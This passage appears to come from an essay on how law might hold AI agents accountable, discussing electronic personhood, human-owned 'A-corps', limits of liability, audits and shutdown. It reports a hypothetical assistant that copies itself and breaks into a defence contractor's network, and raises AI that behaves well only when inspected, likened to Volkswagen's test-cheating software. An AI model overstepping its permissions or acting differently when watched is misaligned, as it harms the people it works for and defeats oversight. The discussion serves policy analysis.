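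In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks the analogy fails for this reason. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. If a driverless car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that nobody can jail an AI system. Chesterman would rather keep people responsible, with strict duties to oversee their systems and set money aside for possible harm.

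But it can be hard to find the right people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the others accepts the blame.

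Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and its contracts and payments would be valid only if they carried its digital certificate. Investigators could then trace each one to an owner. Because a fine would take away resources the AI managers needed for their goals, they would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AI systems they trusted.

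Liability would deter such a company only up to the value of what it owned. Suppose an A-corp with $2 million is considering a plan that will earn $1 million but has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose no more than the $3 million it would have after the plan paid off. Being sued would therefore cost it only $300,000 on average, and the plan still looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay for the damage would charge more than the plan could earn. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the insurance industry and the courts. Ordinary companies also have limited liability, but their managers can go to prison.

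Arbel and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that the human owner could take the A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. A fine matters to the AI only if the money would otherwise have served its own goals, so owners might have to give AI managers a kind of salary to spend as they liked. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest restricting what AI systems may own. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems will seek resources anyway, and that governments can tax or confiscate those resources more easily if registered companies hold them. This seems right as long as governments remain stronger than the companies.

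Audits might work better on AI than on firms in some respects. A public register could limit an agent to purchases of up to $10,000, and a seller's computer could check that limit in a fraction of a second. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can be sure an AI will behave as well unobserved as it does under inspection. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers caught the company by measuring emissions on the road. An AI that understood it was being tested could be much harder to catch, especially if the inspectors relied on copies of the same model.

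A firm can dissolve very quickly. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when American prosecutors charged it in March 2002 with obstructing justice over its audits of the energy company Enron. Clients left, and within six months it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Its staff had to find other jobs, and nobody could restore the firm from a backup. If a court closed an A-corp, copies of the AI that ran it might continue to operate elsewhere, though without the company's money or its right to make contracts.

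Andersen's clients could turn to other large accounting firms, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* warns that an organisation may be unable to do without an AI system even if it keeps the legal right to switch it off. Banks already pose a similar problem. In 2012 American prosecutors let HSBC pay $1.9 billion over its failure to stop money laundering instead of putting it on trial, partly because they feared a conviction might harm the financial system. Fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work would make it easier to shut an AI down, but a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to get rid of both.

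O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, as human employees sometimes do. The law would give the agents duties but not necessarily rights, and would require developers to design them to refuse such orders, at least where the stakes are high. They consider this particularly important in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. The US Congress could refuse to fund government AI agents until tests had shown that they obeyed the law. Developers don't yet know how to guarantee that AI agents will obey the law, but partial success would still be useful, since human employees don't always refuse illegal orders either.

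AI agents that always obeyed the law could still do harm. The Mughal emperor had granted the East India Company the right to tax Bengal, so such agents could have collected those taxes during the famine. They could also sell cigarettes, which is still legal almost everywhere, and lobby for laws that suited the firms they worked for.
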